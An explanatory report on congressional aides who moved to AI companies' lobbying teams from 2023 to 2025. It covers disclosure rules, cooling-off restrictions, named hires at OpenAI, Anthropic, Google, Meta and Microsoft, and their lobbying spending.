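# Congressional aides who moved to AI companies' Washington policy teams, 2023–2025

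## How congressional staff become company lobbyists, and what the public record shows

Between 2023 and 2025, the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google (including its research arm, Google DeepMind), Meta and Microsoft built or enlarged their teams that deal with the US Congress. They filled some of the posts with people who had worked for members of Congress or congressional committees. Such moves are common in Washington and legal within limits that Congress has set. Much of what outsiders can learn about them comes from the reports companies must file when they lobby and from House and Senate payroll records.

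### The jobs in Congress, and why a company wants the people who held them

Every member of Congress has a personal office, the staff who work for that one member. The chief of staff runs the office, controls access to the member and is usually the member's closest political adviser. The legislative director supervises the policy aides, who each follow a few subjects, and recommends which bills to sponsor and how to vote.

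Committee staff draft bills and prepare hearings in the field their House or Senate committee covers. A committee counsel is a lawyer on that staff who writes and revises bill text and negotiates it with the other party's aides. In the Senate, the committee's chair sets job titles and pay for the majority's aides, and the ranking member (the senior member from the other party) does the same for the minority's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Staff Pay, Selected Positions, FY2001-FY2023* (2024). A title such as "counsel" can therefore cover different work from one committee to the next.

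Congressional staff settle much of a bill's wording before any member votes on it. Someone who has done that work knows when an amendment can still be added, which aide is drafting it and what the chair has already refused. Former aides also know the people involved, and economists have tried to measure how much of a lobbyist's value comes from these relationships.

AI companies' need for Washington staff became pressing in 2023. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in May 2023, and that autumn the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held closed forums on AI that included company heads. Google, Meta and Microsoft already had large Washington offices from earlier fights over privacy and competition, while OpenAI and Anthropic had almost no presence there. Companies don't have to state in filings why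 they hire, so this explanation for the hiring rests mostly on its timing.

### Who has to register

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies and lobbying firms to register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House, who publish the working rules in *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (current edition 2025). A person counts as a lobbyist for a client if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying activities take up at least 20 percent of the person's time working for that client over any three-month period.

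A lobbying contact is a spoken, written or electronic communication to a covered official, on a client's behalf, about legislation or certain other federal business. Covered officials in Congress include every member and every aide in a member's, committee's or leadership office, so an email to a junior legislative assistant is enough. Routine questions normally don't count, but they can depending on who asks. In one example from the guidance, a former chief of staff waits out her one-year cooling-off period, then calls her old boss only to ask about the status of a bill. Her client presumably expects the call to help influence the member, and the two officers treat her relationship with the member as an important factor in whether it counts.

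The 20 percent test counts time spent on "lobbying activities", a wider term that covers the contacts themselves and the research, planning and preparation that people do for use in them. The same person must meet both the contact test and the time test to count as a lobbyist. Suppose a law firm has two lawyers working for a client. One spends 15 percent of her time for that client on lobbying activities, including some contacts with officials, and the other spends 25 percent but never contacts anyone. Neither is a lobbyist under the Act, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays.

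Registration also depends on the amount of money involved. A company with an in-house lobbyist (an employee who lobbies for the company itself) does not have to register if its total lobbying expenses do not exceed, and are not expected to exceed, $16,000 a quarter. For an outside firm that lobbies for a paying client, the threshold is $3,500 in income from that client. These figures took effect in January 2025 after an inflation adjustment made every four years, so the thresholds for 2023 and 2024 were slightly lower. *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), from the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, gives the same figures. The threshold is irrelevant for a large AI company, so whether a filing names an employee depends on the share of working time that employee spends lobbying.

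A company must register within 45 days of employing someone to make more than one contact, or of that person making a second contact, whichever comes first, provided the person also meets the time test. The guidance gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a bill and contacts a congressman on 1 June, expecting to do so only once. The company does not have to register at that point. In August her supervisor tells her to follow up, and the company then registers with an effective date of 5 August.

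### How to read the two forms

A company first registers its lobbying on form LD-1, which lists its issue areas, any foreign owner with a large stake, and the name of each employee who lobbies or expects to. It then files a quarterly report (form LD-2) within 20 days of the end of every quarter. The report lists the company's lobbying expenses to the nearest $10,000, the issues, the chambers of Congress and federal agencies contacted, and the lobbyists who worked on each issue area.

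A company lists only its own employees on these forms, and outside lobbyists appear in their own firms' reports. But the company's expense figure includes what it paid those firms, so adding their reported fees to the company's total counts the same money twice.

For each lobbyist, the filer must also disclose any covered official position (a government post of a kind listed in the Act) that the person held in the twenty years before first lobbying for the client. Paid work for a member of Congress or a congressional committee qualifies. Because the twenty years are counted back from the first lobbying for each client, a lobbyist's new employer must make the disclosure again. It does so once, on either the registration or the first quarterly report that adds the person's name.

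Anthropic's *Lobbying Registration* (2024), effective 19 March 2024, lists one lobbyist, Rachel Appleton, and four of her past posts on line 10. Appleton was legislative counsel to Representative Derek Kilmer (2017–2018) and counsel to the Senate Judiciary Committee (2018–2021), then held two posts in the executive branch, the last of which ended in 2022. These dates show that Appleton's move was indirect, meaning that a former aide joined the AI company after one or more jobs outside Congress. In a direct move, the person's last job before the AI company was in Congress. The form has no space for private employment, so it does not show any private jobs Appleton held between 2022 and March 2024. It describes the planned lobbying only as "Artificial intelligence policy".

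OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), for the fourth quarter of 2025, lists $890,000 in expenses and four lobbyists: Meghan Dorn, Justin Oswald, Chan Park and Matt Rimkunas. All four appear under the computer industry and science codes, but only Dorn and Rimkunas appear under copyright. The column for covered official positions is for lobbyists making their first appearance, so the blanks beside all four names don't mean that none of them worked in government. Their past posts have to be looked up in the earliest OpenAI filing that names each of them.

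If a filing lists no covered position for a lobbyist, the person may have held none in the previous twenty years, or the filer may have left one out. GAO audited a random sample of 101 quarterly reports from mid-2024 to mid-2025 and estimated that about 22 percent of all such reports may not have properly disclosed covered positions, with a margin of error of up to nine percentage points. A list of former aides drawn only from the filings would therefore probably miss some.

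### The cooling-off period

An aide who leaves Congress may face a cooling-off period, during which they may not lobby certain former colleagues. The main rules are in section 207(e) of title 18 of the U.S. Code, *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*. They apply to an aide whose rate of basic pay was at least 75 percent of a member's salary for at least 60 days in the final year of the job. Members earn $174,000, so the threshold is $130,500 a year, or $10,875 a month. Congress has kept its pay frozen, and the ethics committees gave the same threshold in 2020, 2024 and 2026, so it was the same for every hire in the period.

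Senate Rule XXXVII, printed in the Senate Ethics Committee's *The Senate Code of Official Conduct* (2021), requires even aides who earned less than the threshold to wait a year before lobbying their old office or committee. The House has no equivalent. The table shows whom a former aide may not lobby for one year under the statute and the Senate rule.

| Last post in Congress | Pay of $130,500 or more | Pay below $130,500 |
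|---|---|---|
| House personal office | The former boss and that member's staff | No restriction |
| House committee | The committee's members and staff, and anyone who sat on it in the aide's last year there | No restriction |
| House leadership office | House leaders and their leadership staff | No restriction |
| Senate personal office | The entire Senate | The former boss and that senator's staff, plus any committee for which the aide did substantive work |
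| Senate committee | The entire Senate | The committee's members and staff |
| Senate leadership office | The entire Senate | The leadership of the aide's own party, and its staff |

The entries for lower-paid Senate aides follow the Senate Ethics Committee's *Employment Negotiations and Recusal Quick Reference* (2020), in which "substantive" work means things like helping to draft a committee's bills or assisting at its hearings. For the House, the plainest statement is in the House Ethics Committee's *Negotiations for Future Employment and Restrictions on Post-Employment for House Staff* (2024). One of its examples is an aide below the threshold who resigns to become a lobbyist. She may lobby the member she has just left, for any client, straight away. (A narrow ban on using confidential information from trade and treaty talks applies to everybody.)

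Many aides earn too little for the restrictions to apply. The Congressional Research Service put 2021 pay in House offices at about $72,000 for a senior legislative assistant and $106,000 for a district director, who runs a member's local offices. For senators' offices, it gave about $68,000 for a legislative aide and $160,000 for a state director (Congressional Research Service, 2024). Job title alone doesn't determine who is covered, because a temporary raise can lift an aide's pay above the threshold. If a House aide earning $120,000 a year, or $10,000 a month, receives a year-end bonus as an $875 increase in the monthly rate for November and December, then leaves in January, the full restrictions apply. The same bonus paid as a lump sum would not count.

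The House Ethics Committee advises that a former aide covered by the statute breaks the ban merely by scheduling a meeting between a new employer and a forbidden office, and may break it by attending one silently. But the aide may advise colleagues behind the scenes from the first day, provided nobody openly attaches the aide's name to the contact. A House chief of staff could join an AI company on Monday, plan its approach to her old boss and send somebody else to the meeting. She could also lobby every other House office and the whole Senate herself that week. A highly paid Senate aide may not lobby any senator during the ban, but can lobby the House immediately.

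Senate Rule XXXVII applies to former Senate aides even if they don't register as lobbyists, provided they work for an entity that employs a registered lobbyist for the purpose of influencing legislation. The rule defines lobbying as any spoken or written communication meant to influence an issue before Congress, with exceptions such as testimony. The statute has more force because it is a criminal law that the Justice Department enforces. The ethics committees' interpretations of the statute are only advisory.

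### What LegiStorm adds

LegiStorm is a commercial website that collects congressional payroll records. Its *About Congressional Staff Salaries* says that the records come from the two chambers' official reports, which the House publishes every three months and the Senate every six, and that the data reach the site some weeks later. The House's reports, the *Statement of Disbursements*, are free to download. LegiStorm's collection is good enough that the Congressional Research Service uses it for its own studies of staff pay.

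A LegiStorm entry gives a person's office, job title, dates and amount paid, with a link to the original page. Readers can use these details to check the past posts listed in a lobbying registration, or to find one that the filer omitted. The dates help show whether a move was direct or indirect. Pay gives some indication of whether the cooling-off rules applied, but LegiStorm warns that its figures are amounts paid in a period, may include bonuses, and can be misleading when scaled up to an annual salary. Its records begin in October 2000, and only subscribers can see the employer and post for entries older than 18 months. An aide's last date on the payroll can also be later than their last day of work, because some offices keep departing staff on the payroll while they use up leave. The House cooling-off year starts from the last payroll date.

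### Gaps in the record

The largest gap in the public record is people who work on policy and never register. An AI company can hire a former committee counsel to analyze bills, write position papers and brief its executives. If that person makes no more than one lobbying contact, or spends less than 20 percent of working time on lobbying activities, their name will not appear in any filing. The company's reported expenses can still include their work. In an example from the Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House, a chief executive flies to Washington to press an official about a contract, and a research assistant writes the talking points. The company must count the trip and a share of both salaries in its quarterly lobbying expenses, but it lists neither person as a lobbyist. GAO's annual audit does not close this gap, because the law does not require the agency to look for organizations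 that should have registered and did not.

Start dates are also imprecise. The effective date on a registration is when the duty to register arose, which may be weeks or months after the person joined. Once a company has registered, it adds new lobbyists on its next quarterly report, so someone who starts on 2 January need not appear until 20 April. A former aide who spends the cooling-off year advising in the background may appear even later. Better-paid aides must notify their chamber's ethics committee within three business days of starting to negotiate for a private job. These notices would date a direct move fairly well, but both committees keep them confidential.

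Whom the lobbyists talk to is the least visible part of the public record. OpenAI's report for late 2025 lists its contacts with Congress only as "U.S. Senate" and "U.S. House of Representatives", which is all the form requires. It does not identify the member, committee or aide contacted, the date of the conversation, or which of the four lobbyists contacted which chamber. A reader can learn from the filing that a former Senate aide lobbied on AI in a quarter when the company contacted the Senate, but not whether that aide contacted their old office.

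## The hires at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI had one in-house lobbyist at the end of 2023 and four at the end of 2025. Anthropic registered its first in March 2024 and had seven by the first quarter of 2026. Of the twelve lobbyists whom OpenAI named in late 2025 or Anthropic named at any time up to mid-2026, eleven had worked for a member of Congress or a committee. Five of the eleven held other jobs between leaving Congress and joining the companies. Two appear to have gone straight from the House to Anthropic. The public record does not show whether the other four came directly from Congress.

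All eleven hires are or were in-house lobbyists. The tables below omit internal job titles because lobbying filings don't include them. "Undated" marks jobs that appear in public accounts without years.

### OpenAI

OpenAI hired its first lobbyist from Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Bloomberg Law reported in December 2023 that Chan Park, formerly Microsoft's senior director of congressional affairs, had joined OpenAI in October and was its only in-house lobbyist. OpenAI's lobbying registration took effect on 3 October 2023, and the company had not lobbied Congress before that quarter.

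The other three arrived over the next two years. The main source for all four hires' jobs in Congress is Legis1, a website that summarizes lobbying filings. It describes them in its account of OpenAI's report for the third quarter of 2025.

| Name | Posts in Congress | Jobs in between | Joined | First filing | Direct move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan Park | General counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee (undated) | Microsoft | October 2023 | Registration, effective 3 October 2023 | No |
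| Matt Rimkunas | 16 years with Senator Lindsey Graham, including as deputy chief of staff (undated) | Breakthrough Energy | April 2024 | Undated, but no later than the third quarter of 2025 | No |
| Meghan Dorn | Senate aide (accounts differ; undated) | Unknown | October 2024 | Undated, but no later than the third quarter of 2025 | Unknown |
| Justin Oswald | Chief of staff to Representative Grace Meng (undated) | Unknown | 2025 | Undated, but no later than the third quarter of 2025 | Unknown |

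Breakthrough Energy, where Rimkunas worked after the Senate, is the clean-energy organization that Bill Gates founded.

Dorn's Senate job is the least certain entry. Legis1 calls Dorn a former staffer of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, while MIT Technology Review, reporting the hire in January 2025, named Senator Graham as the former employer. Both could be right, since aides often move between a senator's office and a committee. The first OpenAI report to name Dorn should settle the question. If Dorn came straight from the Senate on less than $130,500 a year, the job determines which offices Senate rules barred Dorn from lobbying for a year. A job with Graham would have ruled out Graham's office and any committee for which Dorn did substantive work, while a committee job would have ruled out the Foreign Relations Committee. On higher pay, either job would have ruled out the whole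 Senate.

The stakes are lower in Oswald's case because even a well-paid House chief of staff who moved directly would have been barred only from lobbying Meng and Meng's staff.

OpenAI kept hiring in 2026, although less visibly from Congress. In April, Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Lobbying Hires Show Industry's All-Out Influence Approach* (2026) reported that the company had recruited lobbying and policy executives from Meta, TikTok and Google. Some may be former congressional aides, as many technology lobbyists are, but there is no way to count them without names and work histories.

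In September OpenAI announced three more hires, whom Axios named in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (2026). Jessica Schumer, who was chief of staff at the Council of Economic Advisers under President Obama and then led Amazon's public policy work in New York, took charge of policy in the Northeast. Caulder Harvill-Childs, who came from Meta and had worked for the speaker of Georgia's House of Representatives, took the Southeast. Thomas MacLellan, whose past employers include Palo Alto Networks and the National Governors Association, took state cyber defense policy. Axios mentions no job in Congress for any of them. All three work on state policy, and OpenAI hopes that similar laws in a few large states will amount to a national standard while Congress is deadlocked.

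### Anthropic

Rachel Appleton, Anthropic's first in-house lobbyist, joined the company in fall 2023 (Oprysko, 2024, *Anthropic adds first in-house lobbyist*), several months before the registration naming her took effect on 19 March 2024. She may have spent those months on work that didn't require registration. After working in Congress, Appleton had held two executive-branch posts, one in the Justice Department's Office of Legislative Affairs and one as chief policy officer at the Drug Enforcement Administration.

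The most precise source on later arrivals is the company's report for the first quarter of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026), which added three lobbyists and listed their past posts, dated by month. LegiList, a website that republishes filing data, shows shortened versions of earlier disclosures.

| Name | Posts in Congress | Jobs in between | Joined | First filing | Direct move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
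| Rachel Appleton | Legislative counsel, Representative Derek Kilmer (2017–2018); counsel, Senate Judiciary Committee (2018–2021) | Justice Department (2021); DEA (2021–2022) | Autumn 2023 | Registration, March 2024 | No |
| Mary Croghan | House Judiciary and Homeland Security committees (undated) | Unknown | Undated | No later than the third quarter of 2025 | Unknown |
| Jared Powell | Communications director (2019–2021), then chief of staff (2021–May 2024), Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers; chief of staff, Representative Lee (May 2024–April 2025) | None known | 2025 | Second or third quarter of 2025 | Probably |
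| Brian Peters | Press assistant (2001–2003), then legislative assistant (from November 2003), Representative Jay Inslee | Unknown | Undated | No later than the fourth quarter of 2025 | Unknown |
| Anthony Cimino | House Financial Services Committee (August 2007–February 2012) | Unknown | Undated | First quarter of 2026 | No |
| Benjamin Merkel | Senator Patty Murray's office, rising from staff assistant to legislative director (February 2012–February 2024) | White House liaison to the Senate (January 2024–January 2025) | Undated | First quarter of 2026 | No |
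| Justin Maturo | Several House offices from 2011; deputy chief of staff to Representatives Takano (2023–May 2024) and Tran (January 2025–January 2026) | None after leaving Tran | Early 2026 | First quarter of 2026 | Yes, judging by the dates |

The filing gives only the surname, Lee, of Powell's last boss in Congress. This was most likely Laurel Lee of Florida, the only House Republican with that name, since McMorris Rodgers was also a Republican. Maturo also spent eight months at the Defense Department, but that was between two House jobs, so the move from the House to Anthropic still counts as direct. Cimino left the committee fourteen years before first appearing in an Anthropic report and must have worked elsewhere in between.

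Croghan also worked at the housing department from 2019 to January 2021 and at the White House in 2020. Legis1 lists three and a half years of work in the House, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* says Croghan held a senior Republican post on the Judiciary Committee. Neither source gives dates for the House work. If it came after the housing department, Croghan may have moved directly from the House to Anthropic.

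Legis1, a secondary source, reports that Powell was chief of staff to McMorris Rodgers for eleven years, but the disclosed dates leave room for only a little over three. The longer figure presumably covers all the years Powell worked for her.

Leah Harrelson Graham, who has also lobbied for Anthropic since 2025, is the only person with no known job in Congress. LegiList shows a post in legislative affairs at the Commerce Department from 2005 to 2007 and an earlier one at the White House. A congressional job before then could easily be missing, because the disclosure rule covers only the previous twenty years.

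Graham's record also helps date Peters's arrival. Legis1 counts four in-house lobbyists in Anthropic's third-quarter report for 2025 but names only Appleton, Croghan and Powell. The fourth is probably Graham. The federal database gives each lobbyist a record number, and Powell's and Graham's are consecutive, as are those of the three people Anthropic added together in 2026. Peters has a higher number than Powell and Graham, and so probably first appeared in the fourth-quarter report.

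David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of keeping liberal staffers to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda", according to the Examiner. The accusation fits the company's 2025 lobbyists poorly, because although Appleton had served in the Biden administration, Croghan and Powell had both worked for House Republicans. Sacks may have meant policy staff who do not lobby. The three additions of early 2026 fit the accusation slightly better, since Merkel had been the Biden White House's liaison to the Senate and Maturo had worked in Biden's Defense Department.

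By then Appleton had stopped lobbying for Anthropic and does not appear in the company's 2026 reports. Reflection AI, a New York AI company, registered to lobby with effect from 1 April. The Reflection AI (2026) report for the second quarter lists $290,000 in expenses and only one lobbyist, Appleton, a former Senate counsel who had started lobbying for Anthropic about two years earlier.

Anthropic's report for the second quarter of 2026 lists the same seven lobbyists as the first-quarter report. Cimino signed both reports, as Appleton had signed the registration, which suggests a senior role. The lobbyists' assignments partly follow their experience. Powell, who worked at the House Energy and Commerce Committee according to Legis1, is listed under energy and health care, two of that committee's main subjects.

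### Powell and Maturo: lobbying within months of leaving the House

Powell left Lee's office in April 2025, and Anthropic named Powell as a lobbyist no later than its report for July to September, so the gap was six months at most. Maturo had a shorter gap, leaving Tran's office in January 2026 and lobbying for Anthropic before the end of March.

House chiefs of staff often earn more than $130,500, the threshold for the one-year cooling-off period. If Powell did, Powell could not lobby Lee or Lee's staff until April 2026. The earlier job with McMorris Rodgers added no practical restriction, because she had left Congress in January 2025.

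A deputy chief of staff's pay could fall on either side of the threshold. Tran's office is off limits to Maturo until January 2027 if Maturo earned more than the threshold, but open if Maturo earned less. Takano's office is open either way, because Maturo left it in May 2024. Payroll records would show which rule applies to each of them.

Nothing in the filings suggests that Powell or Maturo broke the rules. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports do not show which offices their lobbyists contacted, and both could have lobbied the House full-time without contacting a former boss.

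The restriction doesn't affect Anthropic's other 2026 hires. Merkel's one-year restriction after leaving the Senate would have ended in February 2025, and Cimino's, after leaving the House committee, would have ended in early 2013.

### Former aides who do not register

Some former aides work on policy at these companies without lobbying enough to appear in the filings. Sasha Baker, who once worked for Senator Elizabeth Warren and later took a national security policy post at OpenAI, is probably one of them, since OpenAI's filing for late 2025 does not list Baker. Both companies may well have others, but neither has to publish a list of its policy staff.

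### What the job advertisements asked for

Both companies advertised for people who already knew Congress. By April 2024 OpenAI was looking for a Congressional Lead to run its dealings with the House and Senate, and by July the jobs site Jobgether listed an opening for a deputy. The deputy needed experience in technology policy and an "established Capitol Hill network", with credibility in both parties. Public Affairs Council's *US Congressional Lead, Global Affairs* lists the same network and credibility, along with knowledge of the AI debates in Congress. Rimkunas joined in April and Dorn in October, which is consistent with the dates of the advertisements, but no public source connects either of them to a particular one.

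The April version describes "the" lead, but another version, OpenAI's *US Congressional Lead*, describes "a" lead who will help develop strategy and support the team in meetings and hearings, so OpenAI may have wanted more than one.

Anthropic's advertisements are more specific about whom the new employee should know. *Federal Affairs Manager*, from 2025, asks for someone to build relationships with the staff of the Appropriations and Armed Services committees, which handle federal spending and defense policy, and to turn policy into legislative language. The job was to win money and legal authority for government AI projects. Late that year Anthropic also sought a head of federal government relations with at least 15 years' experience and a structural understanding of how Congress works. Cimino, who first appears in the next quarter's report and signs it, may have got that job.

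Anthropic then began to recruit by party and chamber. It advertised a job titled *External Affairs, US Federal* for someone to build relationships with House Democrats. A copy on another site is dated 4 February 2026, a few weeks after Maturo left a House Democrat's office. In August, Anthropic used the same job title to advertise for someone to lead its work with Senate Republicans.

Anthropic's August vacancy matches a gap in its lobbying team. Among the lobbyists whose past jobs are public, Merkel had worked for a Senate Democrat, Maturo for House Democrats, and Croghan and Powell for House Republicans. None was known to have worked for Senate Republicans, whom Rimkunas had covered for OpenAI since April 2024. This suggests that Anthropic was hiring for access to particular groups of lawmakers as well as knowledge of procedure, since aides from either party can learn how a committee works,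 though an advertisement shows only what the company hoped to get.

### Lobbying spending

The hiring coincided with a steep rise in reported lobbying costs, which include lobbyists' pay. In the table, Anthropic's figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from LegiList. OpenAI's totals for 2024, 2025 and early 2026 come from the Revolving Door Project, a group that monitors corporate influence on government. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) provides the latest figures for both companies.

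| Period | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2023 | About $260,000 | No in-house filing |
| 2024 | Just under $1.8 million | $720,000 |
| 2025 | Nearly $3 million | $3.13 million |
| First quarter of 2026 | $1.02 million | $1.56 million |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $1.2 million | $1.97 million |

The 2023 figure is calculated from Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Maker Enlists Humans to Win Over Fans in D.C. and Beyond* (2024), which reported $340,000 for the first quarter of 2024, a rise of 30 percent. Anthropic had no in-house lobbyist in 2023 but paid two outside firms $280,000 according to Oprysko, or $210,000 according to the Examiner.

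Anthropic's lobbying spending started at $100,000 in the first quarter of 2024, less than a third of OpenAI's. Its largest percentage increase came in the second quarter of 2025, when it rose to $920,000 from $360,000 the quarter before, around the time Powell left the House. Anthropic spent slightly more than OpenAI in 2025. Both companies set spending records in early 2026, as Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) reported, and Anthropic spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Meta, by comparison, spent nearly $6 million in the second quarter alone.

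Several published totals are higher because they include some money twice. Legis1 puts Anthropic's spending up to September 2025 at $4.94 million. That exactly equals the fees of three outside firms plus the amounts in the company's own reports, including both the original and the corrected report for the second quarter of 2025. But the company's figures should already include those fees, and the corrected report replaces the original. Without the double counting, the total is $3.01 million. Legis1's total for OpenAI, $5.33 million, exceeds the company's own reports by about $1.2 million, close to the amount Legis1 says two outside firms received.

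The newest figure probably has the same problem. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from October 2026, puts the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia at about $7.5 million, up 23 percent from the second quarter. That implies about $6.1 million for the second quarter, but the three companies' own reports add up to $4.4 million. Fees that outside firms reported separately would explain the difference. The rise is probably real, but the $7.5 million is not comparable with the figures in the table.

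## The hires at Google, Meta and Microsoft

Public records and press reports identify three former congressional aides who joined these companies between 2023 and 2025: Gerry Petrella and RoseMarie Laughlin at Microsoft, and Stephanie Doherty at Google. There is no evidence that either company hired them specifically to work on AI. Meta has no confirmed hires. The true number is probably higher, because several other former aides work at Microsoft and Meta but their start dates are unknown.

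Many of the companies' lobbyists joined long before the AI boom. According to Legis1, Microsoft's longest-serving lobbyists, Thomas Roesser and Paula Boyd, started there in 2000 and 2003, and Frank Cavaliere, a former staff director of a Senate Commerce subcommittee, started in 2010. A congressional post on a lobbyist's record is therefore weak evidence of when the company hired that person. The table includes only people with evidence of a joining date, plus John Connell, whom Google hired just after the period ended.

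| Name | Company and role | Posts in Congress | Joined | First filing | Direct move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gerry Petrella | Microsoft, general manager for US public policy | Policy director to Senator Chuck Schumer | 2023 | None known | Probably |
| RoseMarie Laughlin | Microsoft, in-house lobbyist | Professional staff member, House Rules Committee (undated) | By April 2025 | Probably first quarter of 2025 | Unknown |
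| Stephanie Doherty | Google, congressional lead for Google Cloud | Counsel, Senate Homeland Security Committee (2013–2014); legislative counsel, Senator Mark Warner (2019–2022) | 2025 | Probably fourth quarter of 2025 | No |
| John Connell | Google, head of government affairs for the US and Canada | Chief of staff to Senator Todd Young | Early 2026 | None known | Yes |

### Google

Google's report for the fourth quarter of 2025 lists seven in-house lobbyists and gives past government posts only for Doherty. That was probably Doherty's first quarter as a Google lobbyist, because the column for past posts is for newcomers and is blank beside Doherty's name in the report for the second quarter of 2026.

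Between leaving the Senate and joining Google, Doherty held two jobs in legislative affairs, the offices that handle an agency's dealings with Congress. According to a profile on The Org, a website that publishes company organization charts, Doherty left Warner's office in 2022 for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then worked at its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, from 2023 to 2025. Doherty also helped negotiate the 2021 infrastructure law while in the Senate, according to an official CISA biography. Any cooling-off period from the Senate job ended in 2023, well before Google hired Doherty.

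Connell moved directly to Google, into a more senior role. Bloomberg Government's *Google Taps Senate GOP Aide to Run US, Canada Government Affairs* (2026) reported on 16 January that Connell would lead Google's work with national, state and local governments and with advocacy groups. As a Senate chief of staff, Connell very likely earned more than $130,500, which would bar Connell from lobbying any senator until about the start of 2027. Connell signed Google's lobbying report for the second quarter of 2026. Consistent with that restriction, the report does not list Connell as a lobbyist under copyright, consumer protection or science, which cover much of Google's AI work.

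### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind appears to rely on Google's lobbyists rather than register its own. *Meet Meta's AI lobbying army* (2024), an analysis of first-quarter 2024 filings by the AI policy publication Transformer, counts DeepMind under its owner, Alphabet. Alphabet had 23 lobbyists registered to work on AI that quarter, eight of whom worked only for Waymo, its self-driving car company. Google's lobbying report for late 2025 covers AI research and generative AI but does not mention DeepMind. A search of the federal lobbying database for DeepMind as a registrant or client would show whether it has registered any lobbyists of its own.

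Google's own lobbyists register through a subsidiary, Google Client Services LLC. *Working the Refs*, a report by the technology watchdog Tech Transparency Project, found that Google moved them into the then-new company in early 2020. The move took the cost of senior executives' lobbying out of Google's reports, though most companies include it in theirs. Google's reported spending might therefore omit the cost of a DeepMind executive lobbying a senator about an AI bill.

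No former congressional aide is known to work on DeepMind's own policy staff, though the filings would not list any who do not lobby. Doherty works for Google Cloud, the company's computing-services business, and Connell's job covers Google as a whole.

### Microsoft

Petrella is the most senior of the three hires from the period. *Lobbying World*, The Hill's column on lobbying moves, describes Petrella as a longtime Schumer aide who helped negotiate almost every major bill of the previous Congress, including the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing. Congress passed that law in 2022, so the move dates to 2023. Schumer praised Petrella on the Senate floor that March, and The Hill mentions no job in between, so the move was probably direct.

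Petrella's cooling-off year would have covered the autumn of 2023, when Schumer held the closed AI forums. Depending on Petrella's pay, Petrella would have been barred from lobbying either the whole Senate or only the Democratic leadership, including Schumer.

Laughlin previously worked for the House Rules Committee, which sets the terms on which most major bills reach the House floor, including which amendments members may offer. Legis1 reports that Microsoft added Laughlin to its team in April 2025. First-quarter lobbying reports were due that month, so this may be the filing date rather than the hiring date. House payroll records would show whether Laughlin came straight from the committee. If so, the cooling-off rules may have barred Laughlin from lobbying the committee for a year.

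Microsoft had 13 in-house lobbyists in the third quarter of 2025, according to Legis1. They included three more former committee aides whose joining dates are unclear: Daniel Lerner, from Senate Armed Services, and Jonathan Schwantes and Danyelle Solomon, both former counsels at Senate Judiciary. Another lobbyist, Anais Carmona, joined the list in 2024, but Legis1 lists no congressional post for her. Chan Park, a former Senate Judiciary aide, left Microsoft for OpenAI in 2023.

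Jenni Katzman has the clearest AI assignment of the former congressional aides at Microsoft. She leads the company's US policy work on intellectual property and digital safety, and also works on the risks of AI-generated images, audio and video, according to a biography published by the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. She was previously general counsel and chief of domestic policy to Senator Ron Wyden. The biography does not give the date she joined Microsoft, so she may not have been hired between 2023 and 2025.

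Microsoft's job advertisements suggest that it treats knowing Congress and knowing AI as separate specialties. Its 2024 advertisement *Director, Congressional Affairs* was for someone to lead the company's dealings with Republican senators. Its 2026 advertisement *Senior Director, Government Affairs* was for a lead strategist on federal AI policy, who would work with the company's researchers and product teams to keep its positions technically sound. At least one AI policy specialist came from the executive branch. According to Duke University's page *Lala R. Qadir* (2025), Microsoft's senior director of technology security and AI policy was previously chief of staff of the national security division in the White House science office. A former congressional aide at Microsoft may therefore spend a good deal of time lobbying on AI while colleagues with other backgrounds work out the company's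 positions.

### Meta

Meta's report for the second quarter of 2025 lists 13 in-house lobbyists and no past government posts for any of them. Meta therefore probably added no former congressional aides that quarter, though GAO's audits show that filers sometimes omit such posts.

At least three of the 13 had worked in Congress. Transformer identifies Courtney Temple as a former legislative director to Senator Thom Tillis, Chris Randle as a former legislative director to Representative Hakeem Jeffries, and Sonia Gill as a former aide to Schumer. All three were lobbying for Meta by the first quarter of 2024, but they could have joined in 2023 or years earlier. The first Meta filing to name each of them would narrow down their start dates.

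Meta's in-house team shrank from 15 lobbyists in early 2024 to 13 in mid-2025. The growth in its AI lobbying came from outside firms. Transformer found that Meta had no outside lobbyists working on AI in the first quarter of 2023. A year later it had 15 at seven firms, which it paid $315,000 for the quarter. Any former aides among these lobbyists work for the firms and are not Meta hires, but hiring firms lets a company add congressional experience quickly without changing its own staff.

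### Telling AI hires from general ones

AI is the main business of OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google, Meta and Microsoft also lobby on many other subjects, and their filings rarely show which lobbyists handle AI.

Meta's reports are the least useful for identifying who lobbied on AI. In mid-2025, AI appeared as "continued conversations on Artificial Intelligence" within a long entry for the computer industry that also covered child safety, online advertising, encryption and payment rules. The entry names all 13 lobbyists but doesn't show how much time each spent on AI.

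Google divides its work more finely. Its report for late 2025 mentions AI under copyright, consumer protection, education, health and science, and lists the lobbyists for each separately. Doherty is listed under consumer protection, which includes the safety and privacy of generative AI, and science, which includes AI research, but not under the other three. Doherty therefore probably lobbies on some AI matters, although the science entry names all seven of Google's lobbyists and also covers quantum computing, semiconductors and forest management.

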